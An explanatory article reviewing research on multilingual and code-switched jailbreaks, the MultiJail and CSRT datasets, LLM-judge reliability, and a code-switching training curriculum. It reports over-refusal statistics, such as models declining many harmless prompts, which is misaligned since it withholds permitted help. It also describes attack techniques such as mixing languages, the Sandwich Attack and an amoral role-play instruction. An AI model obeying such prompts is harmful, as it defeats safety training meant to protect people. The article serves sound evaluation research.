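# Code-switched safety training and refusal in lower-resource languages

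## Code-switching, safety training and how refusal is measured

Developers train large language models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help making a weapon or stalking a former partner. This training works best in English. A model is more likely to comply with the same request in Bengali or Javanese, or to give an irrelevant answer. Prompts that mix several languages in one sentence have also drawn harmful answers in many tests. One proposed remedy is to train models on mixed-language text. Refusals are difficult to count outside English, and the counting method affects whether this training appears to make models refuse more reliably and whether any gain appears to extend to languages and kinds of harm that the training text did not contain.

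### Mixing languages

*Code-switching* is the use of two or more languages within one conversation or text. The switch can fall inside a sentence, as in "I ate dinner 빨리", where the last word is Korean for "quickly". This example comes from *Gradual Code-Switching as Inference-Time Cross-Lingual Representational Alignment for LLMs* (2025), where it is one step in a series that turns an English sentence into a Korean one a few words at a time. The switch can also fall between sentences, as in "I ate dinner quickly. 정말 맛있었어" ("it was really good").

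In *Beyond Monolingual Assumptions*, a survey of 327 studies, Sheth, Sinha and colleagues (2025) estimate that about 43% of the world's population is bilingual and another 13% trilingual. Korean learners of English switch languages when they can't recall a word, but also when they can. One example in *When Language Learners Code-Switch* (2025) is "I'm trying to write a 자기소개서", which uses the Korean word for the personal statement that goes with an application.

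Mixing within a sentence is the harder case for a model, because one language supplies the grammatical frame and another some of the content. Researchers must also choose which words to translate. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, kept an English frame and translated either the words that ask for something or the words that name the harmful act. With Spanish as the second language, this choice changed Mistral Small 4's refusal rate by 13.7 percentage points but made almost no difference for GPT-5.4-mini. Two datasets labelled "code-switched" may therefore test rather different things.

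Much of the mixed text in this field is also synthetic. Yoo, Yang and Lee (2024), in *Code-Switching Red-Teaming*, combined up to ten languages in a query, which people don't do in ordinary speech. By contrast, Akinode, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TukaBench*, had a model draft mixtures of English and one African language, then had human annotators correct them until they sounded natural.

### Where refusal enters a model's training

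A language model learns languages during *pretraining*, when it is trained to predict the next piece of text in a large collection, mostly from the web. It learns to refuse requests in later training. Each language's share of the pretraining text determines how well the model learns it. *Apertus* (2025), the report on an openly documented multilingual model, describes a web collection that covers 1,811 languages in roughly their natural proportions. The developers filtered for quality and toxicity only in the 20 languages with the most text, because the amount of text drops quickly beyond those. The model is therefore trained on less text, and text of lower quality, in smaller languages.

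*Continued pretraining* is an optional stage in which developers train an existing model on more ordinary text, without instructions or refusals, perhaps to strengthen its Korean. Fine-tuning comes next, and the model learns from examples of requests paired with good responses. *Safety fine-tuning* is the part that concerns refusal. It pairs harmful requests with refusals, and usually also includes harmless requests with helpful answers so that the model does not learn to refuse everything.

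Models go through pretraining before safety training, which may explain why refusal weakens outside English. *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) argues that models learn many languages in pretraining, while most work on safety training has focused on English. A model can therefore understand a request in Thai without having learned that the rule about such requests also applies in Thai.

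Developers can add code-switched text during continued pretraining or safety fine-tuning. In continued pretraining, the text contains no refusals, so it can help only indirectly, by linking the languages closely enough in the model that refusals learned in English carry over. In safety fine-tuning, it serves as *augmentation* (altered copies of the training examples) and directly teaches the model to refuse harmful requests in mixed language. Results from other tasks give some reason for caution about the direct approach. Sheth and colleagues report that fine-tuning on mixed text improves results on the kind of text in the training set but limits generalisation to unseen language pairs.

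### Which languages count as lower-resource

A *lower-resource language* has much less training text than English. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (Garg, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that English often makes up more than 90% of training data. Nearly every other language is lower-resource by this definition, so researchers sort these languages further.

Deng and colleagues classified languages by their share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that supplies much pretraining text. Languages with more than 1% of the archive counted as high-resource, those with 0.1% to 1% as medium, and those below 0.1% as low. Korean is in the medium group, while Swahili and Javanese are in the low one. Korean still has a lot of text in absolute terms. In *FineWeb2*, Penedo and colleagues (2025) count 48.6 billion Korean words in their cleaned web collection, about a twelfth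 of their Russian total. An improvement in Korean is therefore weak evidence that Javanese would improve too.

Another common scheme groups languages differently. Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion*, placed languages in six classes, from 0 ("The Left-Behinds") to 5, using the availability of labelled datasets as a main criterion. Doğruöz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge*, treat classes 0 to 3 as low-resource, though they acknowledge that the scheme predates large language models. Their low-resource group includes Thai and Indonesian, which Deng and colleagues class as medium-resource. Penedo and colleagues count more words of Indonesian than of Korean. Swahili is low-resource for Deng and colleagues but the best-resourced African language in *TukaBench*. Because the same language can get different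 labels in different papers, its name is more informative than its label.

### The MultiJail dataset

The standard test set in this area is MultiJail, which Deng and colleagues published in 2023. (A *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets a model to do what its safety training should prevent.) They started with 315 harmful English prompts. Fifteen came from OpenAI's report on GPT-4, and the other 300 were the opening lines of conversations in which people hired by Anthropic had tried to provoke a model into bad behaviour. Native speakers translated all of them into nine languages, and other native speakers checked a sample. The languages are Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese (high-resource), Arabic, Korean and Thai (medium), and Bengali, Swahili and Javanese (low). Including the English originals, the set has 3,150 prompts covering 18 safety issues.

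Each response on MultiJail gets one of three labels. *Unsafe* means it contains harmful content or directly answers the harmful request. *Invalid* means it is irrelevant to the request or isn't natural language. *Safe* covers everything else, including harmless responses that aren't refusals, so the safe rate is not quite a refusal rate.

The table gives the percentage of responses labelled unsafe and the percentage labelled invalid when three models received only the translated prompts. The models are old now, but the pattern in the labels is still worth examining.

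| Language (band) | ChatGPT unsafe | ChatGPT invalid | GPT-4 unsafe | GPT-4 invalid | Llama2-chat unsafe | Llama2-chat invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.6 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Korean (medium) | 9.8 | 1.6 | 3.8 | 0.6 | 4.8 | 14.3 |
| Bengali (low) | 28.3 | 8.3 | 12.7 | 4.1 | 1.3 | 40.6 |
| Swahili (low) | 7.9 | 0.3 | 6.4 | 1.6 | 2.9 | 38.4 |
| Javanese (low) | 8.6 | 11.4 | 11.4 | 13.3 | 1.0 | 20.3 |

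Deng and colleagues report that low-resource languages carry about three times the risk of high-resource ones. For ChatGPT, an average of 14.9% of responses were unsafe in low-resource languages, compared with 4.3% in high-resource ones. Without Bengali, the low-resource average would drop to about 8%, below the medium-resource average of 11%. ChatGPT was less often unsafe in Swahili and Javanese, both low-resource languages, than in Korean, a medium-resource one. GPT-4's results better fit the expected pattern of more unsafe responses in languages with fewer resources. Resource level therefore predicts risk on average, but individual languages can differ considerably from that pattern.

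Deng and colleagues repeated the test with an English instruction attached to each prompt, telling the model to play an amoral character who never refuses. ChatGPT's average unsafe rate outside English rose from 10% to 81%, and the differences between the bands nearly disappeared. The team also used the dataset to evaluate Self-Defence, a method in which a model generates its own multilingual safety training data.

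### Why an irrelevant answer can pass for safety

The usual measure of failure is the *attack success rate*, the share of harmful prompts that receive an unsafe answer. The *refusal rate* is the share of prompts that the model declines to answer. On harmful prompts, the two rates add up to nearly 100% in English, but they can fall well short of that in a language the model understands poorly, because the model often misreads the request and writes about something else.

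Suppose a researcher sends a model 100 harmful prompts in each of three situations. The numbers are invented.

| Invented case | Refusals | Irrelevant answers | Unsafe answers | Attack success rate | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 90 | 0 | 10 | 10% | 90% |
| Lower-resource language | 52 | 40 | 8 | 8% | 52% |
| Same language, after training that improves comprehension | 74 | 8 | 18 | 18% | 74% |

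A lower attack success rate makes the model look slightly safer in the lower-resource language than in English, but it refused 38 fewer requests and failed to understand 40. One correction is to count unsafe answers only among the relevant ones, which gives 8 out of 60, or 13%, compared with 10% in English.

In the last row, refusals rose by 22 points, but the attack success rate also more than doubled. Researchers who published only one of these rates could use the same responses to report that the training had succeeded or failed, depending on which rate they chose.

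On MultiJail, an open model called Vicuna gave unsafe answers to 57% of English prompts and 23% of Bengali ones. But 75% of its Bengali answers were invalid and only 2% were safe, so the lower unsafe rate does not show that it was safer in Bengali. Llama2-chat had the lowest average unsafe rate outside English of any model that Deng and colleagues tested, at 2.8%, but 22.5% of its answers there were invalid. The researchers decline to say how much of the low unsafe rate reflects safety.

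More recent models show a milder version of the same pattern. Akinode and colleagues label each response as jailbroken, refused or *deflected*, meaning it neither complies nor refuses. When they moved from English to six African languages, the average attack success rate across their models rose only from 15.8% to 17.2%, but refusals fell from 78.1% to 62.7% and deflections rose from 6.1% to 20.1%. GPT-3.5, an older model, had a slightly lower attack success rate in the African languages than in English, but its refusal rate fell from 56% to 18%.

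Attack success rate is arguably the right measure of how much harm a given model does today, since an irrelevant answer harms nobody. But safety that depends on a model misunderstanding prompts goes away when comprehension improves. Akinode and colleagues tested models on prompts they wrote around African settings. Grok-3 deflected about half of the Amharic prompts and gave harmful answers to 13%, while its successor, Grok-4.3, deflected 27% and gave harmful answers to 18%. Mixing English into a prompt can also improve comprehension. Their prompts that mixed English with an African language drew fewer deflections than the same prompts in the African language alone, but the attack success rate rose for some models and languages and fell for others.

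Code-switched training is supposed to improve comprehension, so any study of it needs all three numbers. Published work often omits at least one. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter, 2025) reuses the MultiJail labels but reports only unsafe rates, and lists this omission among its limitations.

A model could reach a perfect refusal rate by refusing everything, so researchers also measure *over-refusal*, the share of harmless requests that a model declines. The result depends heavily on which harmless requests they pick. Garg and colleagues used ordinary instructions in five Indian languages, and their four models refused 6.9% of them. Akinode and colleagues used harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as a request for a guide to getting an edge in online exams. GPT-5.2 refused 72% of these in English and 45% to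 68% in the African languages.

Refusal and over-refusal tend to rise and fall together. When Garg and colleagues added a note to tell the models that they were taking a safety test, refusal of harmful prompts in the Indian languages rose by 14.4 points, and refusal of harmless prompts rose to 11.3%. Any intervention that makes a model more likely to refuse in general can increase refusal of harmful prompts, so such an increase means little without the refusal rate for harmless prompts.

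### How far to trust automatic judges

Native speakers are expensive, so most of the percentages above come from an automatic judge, another language model that receives the prompt, the response and some definitions and returns a label. Deng and colleagues translated every response into English and had GPT-4 label the translation. In a pilot study, its labels closely matched human labels, but the humans read the same translations, so the check could not catch distortions introduced by translation. Atil and colleagues did not translate the responses because judging was more accurate without translation in their early trials.

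Raw agreement between a judge and a human can be misleading. If 90 of 100 responses are refusals, a judge that labels every response a refusal agrees with the humans 90% of the time without distinguishing refusals from other responses. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for the agreement expected by chance. It is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), which is 0 for this judge and 1 for a perfect one. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that, in practice, raw agreement can substantially overstate how consistent judges are when one label dominates.

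Recent studies comparing LLM judges with native speakers found surprisingly different levels of agreement. Akinode and colleagues had three speakers of each language label responses independently and used the majority label. GPT-4.1, acting as judge, matched that label 80% of the time in Swahili, 61% in Yorùbá and 57% in Amharic. Newer judges did only slightly better. Gemini 3.5 raised the average across six languages from 65% to 70%, but did worse than GPT-4.1 in Swahili. *AfriGuard* (2026), which also covers African languages, reports that humans agreed with over 87% of the judge's labels. Garg and colleagues found kappas between 0.85 and 0.91 in four Indian languages, but only 0.56 in Telugu, where four prompts caused most of the disagreement.

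Agreement rates may differ partly because some reviewers saw the judge's label before giving their own. In the study by Garg and colleagues, one reviewer per language marked the judge's label right or wrong, and the *AfriGuard* reviewers seem to have done something similar. People who see an answer first tend to go along with it, and the lower *TukaBench* figures come from people who worked independently. The difficulty of the material matters too. In *BabelSafe* (2026), which covers 13 language settings, human agreement with machine-made labels averaged 81.6% overall but 72.6% on responses that its creators deliberately placed near the line between safe and unsafe.

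This problem also affects larger languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint exercise in ten languages by government AI safety bodies. The judge and the human annotators disagreed most often in Japanese, on 18.9% of labels, followed by Telugu at 15.0%. The rate for Korean was 6.7%. Typically, the judge had accepted a response that opened with a warning but then supplied the harmful content.

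The Japanese team published its full counts. Among 400 responses from one model, humans found 152 refusals and 81 unacceptable responses, while the judge found 67 and 41. The judge's errors on each measure all went in one direction, so it undercounted both.

Refusals should be easier to spot than unsafe compliance, since many open with a stock apology. Zhou and colleagues found that their judges agreed with humans more on refusal than on unsafe compliance, and they recommend reporting the two separately, but their prompts mixed only English, Chinese and Spanish. Vij and colleagues observed that models answering in Korean, Japanese, French or Farsi often avoid a blunt "no", which would be impolite, and suggest a legal alternative instead. A judge looking for an explicit refusal will miss those responses. In Swahili, the judge missed even an explicit refusal that began "Samahani, siwezi" ("Sorry,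 I can't").

Human judgments also vary. Atil and colleagues measured agreement among their native-speaking annotators at 0.86 in English and 0.72 in Korean, where 1 is perfect agreement. The Korean team in the government exercise noted that the same reviewer sometimes reached a different verdict on a second reading.

Researchers often don't validate automatic judges in the settings where validation is most needed. Doğruöz and colleagues examined 33 papers that used automatic judges in multilingual or low-resource settings. Eight did not compare the judge with any human or reference labels, and three of those eight used it on output in low-resource languages. In others, researchers validated the judge in English and assumed that the result held for other languages.

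Fine-tuning can also change the language a model replies in, and replies in the wrong language are common. In one part of the Japanese test, 62% of the responses were in English. If a model answers in Korean before training and in English afterwards, the judge may become more accurate as the model's behaviour changes, and comparing the two scores cannot separate these effects. To separate them, native speakers would have to label a sample of responses from both versions of the model without knowing which version wrote them.

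## The Code-Switching Red-Teaming dataset

The Code-Switching Red-Teaming dataset (CSRT) contains 315 harmful prompts that mix about eight languages each on average. (*Red-teaming* means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) Yoo, Yang and Lee (2024) made it from the MultiJail prompts and tested ten models on it. They published a full comparison for six of the models, which on average refused 97% of the English originals but only 54% of the mixed versions.

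The paper first appeared in June 2024, and Yoo and colleagues presented it at ACL, a leading computational linguistics conference, in July 2025. They tested the commercial models in May and June 2024, so the scores are for models that are now more than two years old.

### Making the prompts

Yoo and colleagues gave GPT-4o each MultiJail prompt in English and its nine translations, and asked for one sentence that switches among all ten languages. GPT-4o often left some out, so the sentences average 7.8 languages. English makes up 20.9% of the text, and each of the other languages makes up between 7.5% and 10.4%.

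They then kept all of GPT-4o's output without filtering, correcting or regenerating any of it. They reasoned that code-switched text is incomplete by nature, so its quality matters less. The samples in the paper make this hard to accept. One starts with "my" in English and then repeats the word in Chinese. Another omits the part of the English prompt where the writer mentions being suicidal. Some words labelled as Javanese, such as "yang" and "untuk mereka", are standard Indonesian, a language with much more training text.

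Lost content can distort the scores. A model given the mixed prompt may be answering a milder request than the original. The judge also receives the prompt in English and may assess the answer against that version.

Zhou and colleagues point out that a model writing code-switched prompts can change more of the wording than translation requires. To avoid this, they cut a phrase out of an English sentence, translated it by machine and put it back. They also had a language model check the resulting 3,355 prompts, and it rejected 270 for losing the original intent. The check was sometimes too strict, since it rejected 24 unaltered English prompts, but CSRT had no check at all.

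### Three scores for each response

GPT-4o also judged the responses, scoring each from 0 to 1 for harmful content, refusal and comprehension. The attack success rate is the average of the harm scores. A response that opens with an apology and then supplies the harmful content anyway can count as both a refusal and a successful attack, so the refusal and attack success rates can add up to more than 100%. Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, did this in 19.7% of its responses.

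To test GPT-4o as a judge, one of the researchers graded 120 responses to mixed prompts by hand. GPT-4o's scores had reported correlations with these grades of 90.4% for harm, 86.1% for refusal and 92.5% for comprehension. Llama Guard, Meta's model for detecting unsafe text, reached only 61.0% for harm. Models tended to answer mixed prompts in English, which is easier for the judge to grade than Javanese.

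The hand-graded sample did not include responses to the English prompts, and their scores look odd. GPT-4o refused 99.2% of the English prompts but had an attack success rate of 13.7%. GPT-3.5-turbo had a rate of 15.4%, whereas a year earlier Deng and colleagues found only 0.6% of ChatGPT's answers to the same 315 prompts unsafe. It seems more likely that the judge gave partial harm scores to harmless refusals than that many refusals went on to give harmful details. The differences between languages are therefore more informative than the absolute rates.

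### The main comparison

The table gives attack success rates, in per cent, for the English, Korean and Javanese versions of the prompts and for the mixed version.

| Model | English | Korean | Javanese | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 15.4 | 16.6 | 19.0 | 29.5 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 19.4 | 21.0 | 26.0 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1.3 | 13.4 | 8.9 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 16.3 | 22.5 | 28.6 | 33.6 |
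| Qwen 1.5 7B | 20.5 | 30.2 | 41.1 | 46.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 18.1 | 27.4 | 37.2 | 43.2 |

Mixed prompts had the highest attack success rate for every model except Claude 3 Sonnet. The average rate across the six models was 14.2% for English prompts, 26.0% for Javanese prompts and 30.4% for mixed prompts. Using Javanese alone accounts for nearly three-quarters of the increase over English, and mixing adds about four percentage points.

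Yoo and colleagues also compared CSRT with the Sandwich Attack, an earlier method that surrounds a harmful question with harmless ones in lower-resource languages. Unlike CSRT, the Sandwich Attack switches languages between sentences rather than within them. Switching within sentences was only slightly more effective than the Sandwich Attack, which averaged 28.0%. For Qwen 1.5 7B, the difference was less than one percentage point.

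The abstract gives a different figure for the main result, 46.7% more successful attacks than in English, and later papers repeat it. The published scores don't support this figure. The average rose from 14.2% in English to 30.4% with mixed languages, an increase of about 16 percentage points, or 114% in relative terms. The English average is 46.7% of the mixed average, so the researchers may have divided the two numbers the wrong way round. If so, the abstract understates the effect.

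The effect of mixing languages also varied by type of harm. For GPT-3.5-turbo, the attack success rate rose from 0% in English to 7.6% on prompts asking for hate speech, and from 2.0% to 17.1% on prompts asking for biased content. The rate for non-violent crime was already 24.3% in English and rose only to 30.5%. Some of these categories are small, though. The 7.6% for hate speech is equivalent to about three of 38 prompts.

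### What the comprehension score adds

A response gets a low comprehension score if it is irrelevant, misreads the request, or only remarks on the languages in the prompt. For example, one model replied to a violent request with a list of translations of "how to cut".

The next table shows the three scores averaged over the same six models. The last column is the attack success rate divided by the comprehension rate, an estimate of how often a relevant response was harmful.

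| Prompts | Attack success | Refusal | Comprehension | Harmful share of relevant responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 14.2 | 97.5 | 92.8 | 15 |
| Korean | 21.6 | 81.6 | 87.0 | 25 |
| Javanese | 26.0 | 61.7 | 63.2 | 41 |
| Sandwich Attack | 28.0 | 58.6 | 70.2 | 40 |
| Mixed | 30.4 | 54.2 | 74.4 | 41 |

On this estimate, mixed prompts were on average no more dangerous than Javanese ones. They drew more harmful answers overall because the models understood more of them. The harmful share was higher for mixed prompts with GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o and Mistral 7B, but higher for Javanese prompts with the other three models.

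The judge also has instructions to count a bare refusal as a sign of comprehension. A model that refused any strange-looking text would score well without understanding it, so the comprehension score is reliable only when the prompt contains nothing to refuse.

Yoo and colleagues ran such a test in another version of the paper, using 300 general-knowledge questions mixed in the same way. Average comprehension was 97% in English, 81% for the mixtures and 71% in Bengali alone. The models therefore did better on questions that mixed ten languages than on questions in Bengali, a lower-resource language, perhaps because the mixtures included words from languages they handled well.

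Comprehension of the harmful mixtures was lower, at 74%, and the researchers conclude that unsafe content itself makes a prompt harder to understand. But the harmless mixtures used German, Japanese, Brazilian Portuguese and Hindi in place of Vietnamese, Arabic, Thai and Javanese. Most of those four languages have more training text than the ones they replaced, which could explain the gap.

### Which features of the mixture matter

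Yoo and colleagues tested whether the number of languages matters. For each of the 315 original prompts, GPT-4o wrote a version mixing every possible combination of two, four, six, eight or all ten of the languages. That makes 511 combinations (45 + 210 + 210 + 45 + 1) per prompt and 160,965 prompts in total, although the abstract of one version of the paper gives the number as 16,000. The researchers sent these prompts to GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B.

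For both models, the attack success rate rose with the number of languages and was highest with all ten. The paper shows these rates only in plots. The trend isn't due to a larger share of lower-resource languages, because each language appears equally often across all the combinations of a given size. But the plots leave out the refusal and comprehension scores, so they don't show whether the models refused less or understood more.

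The researchers also tested whether the languages' resource levels were related to attack success. They assigned a weight of 0 to English, 1 to high-resource languages, 2 to medium-resource languages and 3 to low-resource languages, then added up the weights in each six-language mixture. The totals ranged from 7 to 15, and mixtures with higher totals tended to have higher attack success rates.

English has a weight of 0, so every mixture with a total of 7 or 8 must include it, and none with a total of 14 or 15 can. The models may therefore have become less safe because the prompts contained more Bengali and Javanese, or because they contained no English. Comparing only mixtures that include English would separate these explanations.

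Yoo and colleagues also tested whether the method needs MultiJail's human translations. They gave a language model only the English prompts and had it translate them before mixing. Average comprehension rose from 74% to 85% and refusals from 54% to 62%, while the attack success rate fell from 30.4% to 26.2%, still well above the rate for English prompts. They suspect that human translators used slang and indirect wording, while machine translations are formal and direct and so easier to recognise as harmful. If they are right, part of the effect in the main comparison comes from word choice and would not appear with plainer translations.

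In the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, larger models understood the mixed prompts better, refused more of them and gave fewer harmful answers. Better comprehension therefore does not necessarily lead to more harmful answers.

### Do the prompts resemble bilingual writing?

The CSRT samples combine up to ten languages and often have no consistent grammar, whereas bilingual people usually mix two languages within one grammatical frame.

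CSRT is a fair test of deliberate attacks, because someone trying to get past a model's safety training can send any text that works, however unnatural. It is weaker evidence of how a model responds to people who ordinarily write in a mixture of Korean and English, and better refusal on CSRT would not show that the model had improved for them.

Yoo and colleagues reply that even two-language mixtures drew more harmful answers than single-language prompts, and that mixtures such as Chinese and English are common in everyday life. But only 9 of their 45 language pairs include English. The other 36 include pairs such as Thai and Swahili, which few people mix. An average over all 45 is therefore weak evidence about the common pairs, and the paper has no separate results for them.

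Results vary among studies that use fewer languages in each prompt. *Attributional Safety Failures in Large Language Models under Code-Mixed Perturbations* (2025) reports large effects in three small open models. On the general prompts in its Arabic test, mixing languages raised the attack success rate from 5% to 70% for phi-4B, but only from 32% to 42% for Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4o was the only judge. Akinode and colleagues tested more natural mixtures of two languages and found that the direction of the effect varied by model and language.

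The choice of which words to switch can also matter, as it did for Mistral Small 4 in the test by Zhou and colleagues. For Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek, most of the differences were about five points, and none remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. CSRT cannot be used to measure these effects because GPT-4o chose freely which words to switch in each prompt.

*Going PLACES* (2026) also provides some evidence from prompts that people wrote themselves. Participants in its challenges tried to get unsafe pictures from image generators, and many of their prompts mixed languages. The researchers ran these prompts through ShieldGemma, a model that flags harmful text, both as written and with the non-English parts translated into English. ShieldGemma flagged 2.13% of the prompts only after translation. Because it flagged fewer than 10% in either form, this means it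 missed more than a fifth of the prompts it caught in English when they were in mixed form. This result concerns a filter, and a language model's own refusals may behave differently.

### Results on newer models

In *MPO*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran CSRT on three open models released after the original tests. The table gives their attack success rates, in per cent, before any extra safety training. The single-language columns come from MultiJail.

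| Model | English | Korean | Bengali | Swahili | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.6 | 52.4 | 49.5 | 37.8 | 18.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.5 | 14.6 | 20.3 | 14.6 | 4.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.7 | 15.9 | 73.0 | 98.1 | 34.6 |

Mixed prompts again succeeded more often than English ones, but here they succeeded much less often than Bengali or Swahili ones. For Llama 3.1 8B, they also succeeded far less often than Korean ones. In the original study, mixed prompts had succeeded more often than prompts in any single language for most models.

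Part of the difference could come from the scoring. Zhao and colleagues count irrelevant answers as successful attacks, which raises the rate in any language that a model understands poorly. This mostly explains Qwen2.5's 98.1% in Swahili, where the model often wrote text unrelated to the prompt. But scoring can't explain the whole difference, because models in the original study also refused fewer of the mixed prompts than of the Javanese ones, and irrelevant answers don't count as refusals there either. The newer models may handle mixed prompts better, or the two judges may have recognised refusals differently. Running both scoring methods on the same responses would settle the question.

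Other researchers have used CSRT to test safety classifiers, which are separate models that label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. In *PolyGuard* (2025), all the classifiers except Llama Guard 3 did considerably worse on the mixed prompts than on the English ones. *CREST* (2025) reports a similar decline for the existing classifiers in its comparison, except for two built on Qwen models in the PolyGuard family. The two studies therefore disagree about which classifiers avoid the decline.

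*PolyGuard* also tested classifiers on a second dataset in three forms: English, fully translated and code-switched. The classifiers did best in English and worst on the full translations, with the code-switched text in between. Zhao and colleagues also found mixed-language text harder than English but easier than a lower-resource language alone.

### An evaluation without training

Yoo and colleagues found that several models in 2024 refused mixed-language prompts less reliably than English ones. They state in their appendix that they did not train any models, so their results do not show whether training on mixed-language prompts would help, or whether any improvement would extend to prompts written only in Korean or Javanese.

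*Code Mixologist* (2026), a guide to building models for mixed-language text, cites CSRT in advising developers to include harmful code-mixed examples in safety training. The advice is plausible, but CSRT provides evidence only of the problem, not of whether this training fixes it. Training a model on CSRT itself would also make both CSRT and MultiJail unreliable tests of that model, because all of CSRT's prompts are versions of those in MultiJail.

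Claude's unusual result is the original study's closest evidence about training. Most MultiJail prompts came from Anthropic's own red-teaming data, so the researchers suspect that Anthropic had trained Claude 3 on the English originals. If so, Claude 3 Sonnet's English training carried over better to prompts mixing ten languages (3.2% attack success rate) than to Korean prompts (13.4%). The larger Claude 3 Opus showed a similar pattern (3.2% for the mixtures and 7.8% for Korean). But Sonnet refused only 67% of the mixed prompts, and the paper has no direct evidence of what Anthropic used in training.

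## The code-switching curriculum and its refusal results in Korean

Haneul Yoo and Hwaran Lee, two of the three researchers behind CSRT, also worked on *Code-Switching Curriculum Learning for Multilingual Transfer in LLMs* (Yoo, Park et al., 2024), which describes training models on mixed-language text to improve their general ability in Korean. The training text was not designed to teach refusal, but the paper reports one safety test. The model trained with this method refused 72.8% of harmful Korean prompts, while one trained only on ordinary Korean and English text refused 71.5%.

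Yoo and colleagues first released the paper in November 2024 and published it through ACL in July 2025. The abstract describes the method as a way to weaken the link between how much text a language has and how safely a model behaves in it. The method clearly improved the models' Korean, but the evidence that it improved refusal is much weaker.

### From mixed sentences to ordinary text

A *curriculum* is a training set presented in a planned order, usually from easy to hard. Yoo and colleagues modelled theirs on how people learn a second language. Learners first mix in words from a language they know, then manage whole sentences in the new one, and eventually stop switching between the two.

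The curriculum begins with word-level switching. The researchers gave GPT-4o a Korean sentence with its English translation and asked for one sentence that mixed the two. One result, from a talk about preschool funding, begins "오늘 talk에서는 a different idea를 말씀드리려고 합니다" ("In today's talk I'd like to present a different idea"). The grammar is Korean, and the English words take Korean endings. Sentences switch language 5.3 times on average, with Korean stretches of about four words and English ones of about two. GPT-4o sometimes expressed the same thing in both languages, for example by following the Korean word for "adult" with the English one. People don't usually do this, but the researchers suggest it may help a model connect the two words.

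In the sentence-level stage, whole sentences alternate between the languages. A passage might read "아침에 비가 왔어요. So I took the bus." (The Korean means "It rained this morning.") The English sentence is meant to continue the passage rather than translate the Korean one. However, some of the source collections consist of unrelated sentences, so two neighbouring sentences may share only a subject area or a style.

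The last stage uses single-language text, half Korean and half English. The Korean half would contain passages such as "아침에 비가 왔어요. 그래서 버스를 탔어요", which is the example above written entirely in Korean. The English half guards against *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a model loses earlier abilities as it learns new material.

Each stage has about a billion tokens (words or pieces of words), for a total of three billion. This is a small amount for continued pretraining. Yoo and colleagues mention other projects that used 100 billion tokens for Japanese and 400 billion for Hindi.

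### What the curriculum did for Korean

The main experiment used the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2, an open model trained mostly on English and Chinese. Yoo and colleagues compared training on the curriculum with training on ordinary Korean text alone, and on ordinary Korean and English text together. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on four tests. K-MMLU contains exam questions in Korean, MMLU contains exam questions in English, CLIcK covers Korean language and culture, and GSM8K contains school mathematics problems in English.

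| Further training | K-MMLU | CLIcK | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5 | 44.2 | 70.3 | 62.3 |
| Korean text | 50.3 | 52.7 | 62.8 | 56.4 |
| Korean and English text | 49.8 | 55.1 | 66.7 | 57.8 |
| Curriculum | 54.1 | 64.6 | 67.0 | 57.9 |

The curriculum gave the best results in Korean, 9.5 points higher on CLIcK than training on ordinary Korean and English text. It also improved translation in both directions. But every kind of further training, including the curriculum, lowered the model's English scores. Refusals that a model learned mostly in English could weaken in the same way.

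The advantage also appeared in smaller models. On a multilingual version of MMLU, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2 answered 49.4% of the Korean questions correctly after training on the curriculum and 38.9% after training on ordinary text. Google's Gemma 2 (2B) and Microsoft's Phi 3.5 (3.8B) scored about six and seven percentage points higher, respectively, with the curriculum than with ordinary text.

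The model mixed languages in its own answers no more often after training on code-switched text than after training on ordinary text. In a Korean summarisation task, 3.6% of outputs contained some switching after either kind of training, up from 0.7% before. This matters for the safety test because a judge can score replies differently depending on their language.

### The refusal results

Yoo and colleagues ran the safety test on the smaller, 1.5-billion-parameter model, using harmful prompts from MultiJail and CSRT in English, Korean, and a mixture of the two. GPT-4o scored the responses under the same instructions as in the CSRT study. The table gives the averages in per cent. "Ordinary" means the model trained on ordinary Korean and English text.

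| Prompts | Attack success, ordinary | Attack success, curriculum | Refusal, ordinary | Refusal, curriculum | Comprehension, ordinary | Comprehension, curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.3 | 27.0 | 82.0 | 82.4 | 90.1 | 90.4 |
| Korean | 34.8 | 34.1 | 71.5 | 72.8 | 84.7 | 86.7 |
| Mixed | 38.6 | 35.2 | 68.2 | 70.1 | 80.3 | 85.4 |

Yoo and colleagues describe the curriculum model as robust to these attacks, apart from the attack success rate in English. "Robust" seems too strong for a model that failed to refuse more than a quarter of the Korean prompts. The curriculum also did little to close the gap between Korean and English refusal rates. The Korean rate was 10.5 points below the English rate after training on ordinary text and 9.6 points below after the curriculum.

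If the test used all 315 MultiJail prompts, the improvement in Korean amounts to about four more refusals and two fewer harmful answers. With that many prompts, chance alone could easily produce a difference of several points. The margin of error on the difference between two refusal rates near 72% is about seven points either way, assuming the two sets of responses are independent. The true margin is probably smaller because both models answered the same prompts, but calculating it would require the scores for individual prompts. The table also gives only one figure for each model, so it does not show how much the results would vary between training runs.

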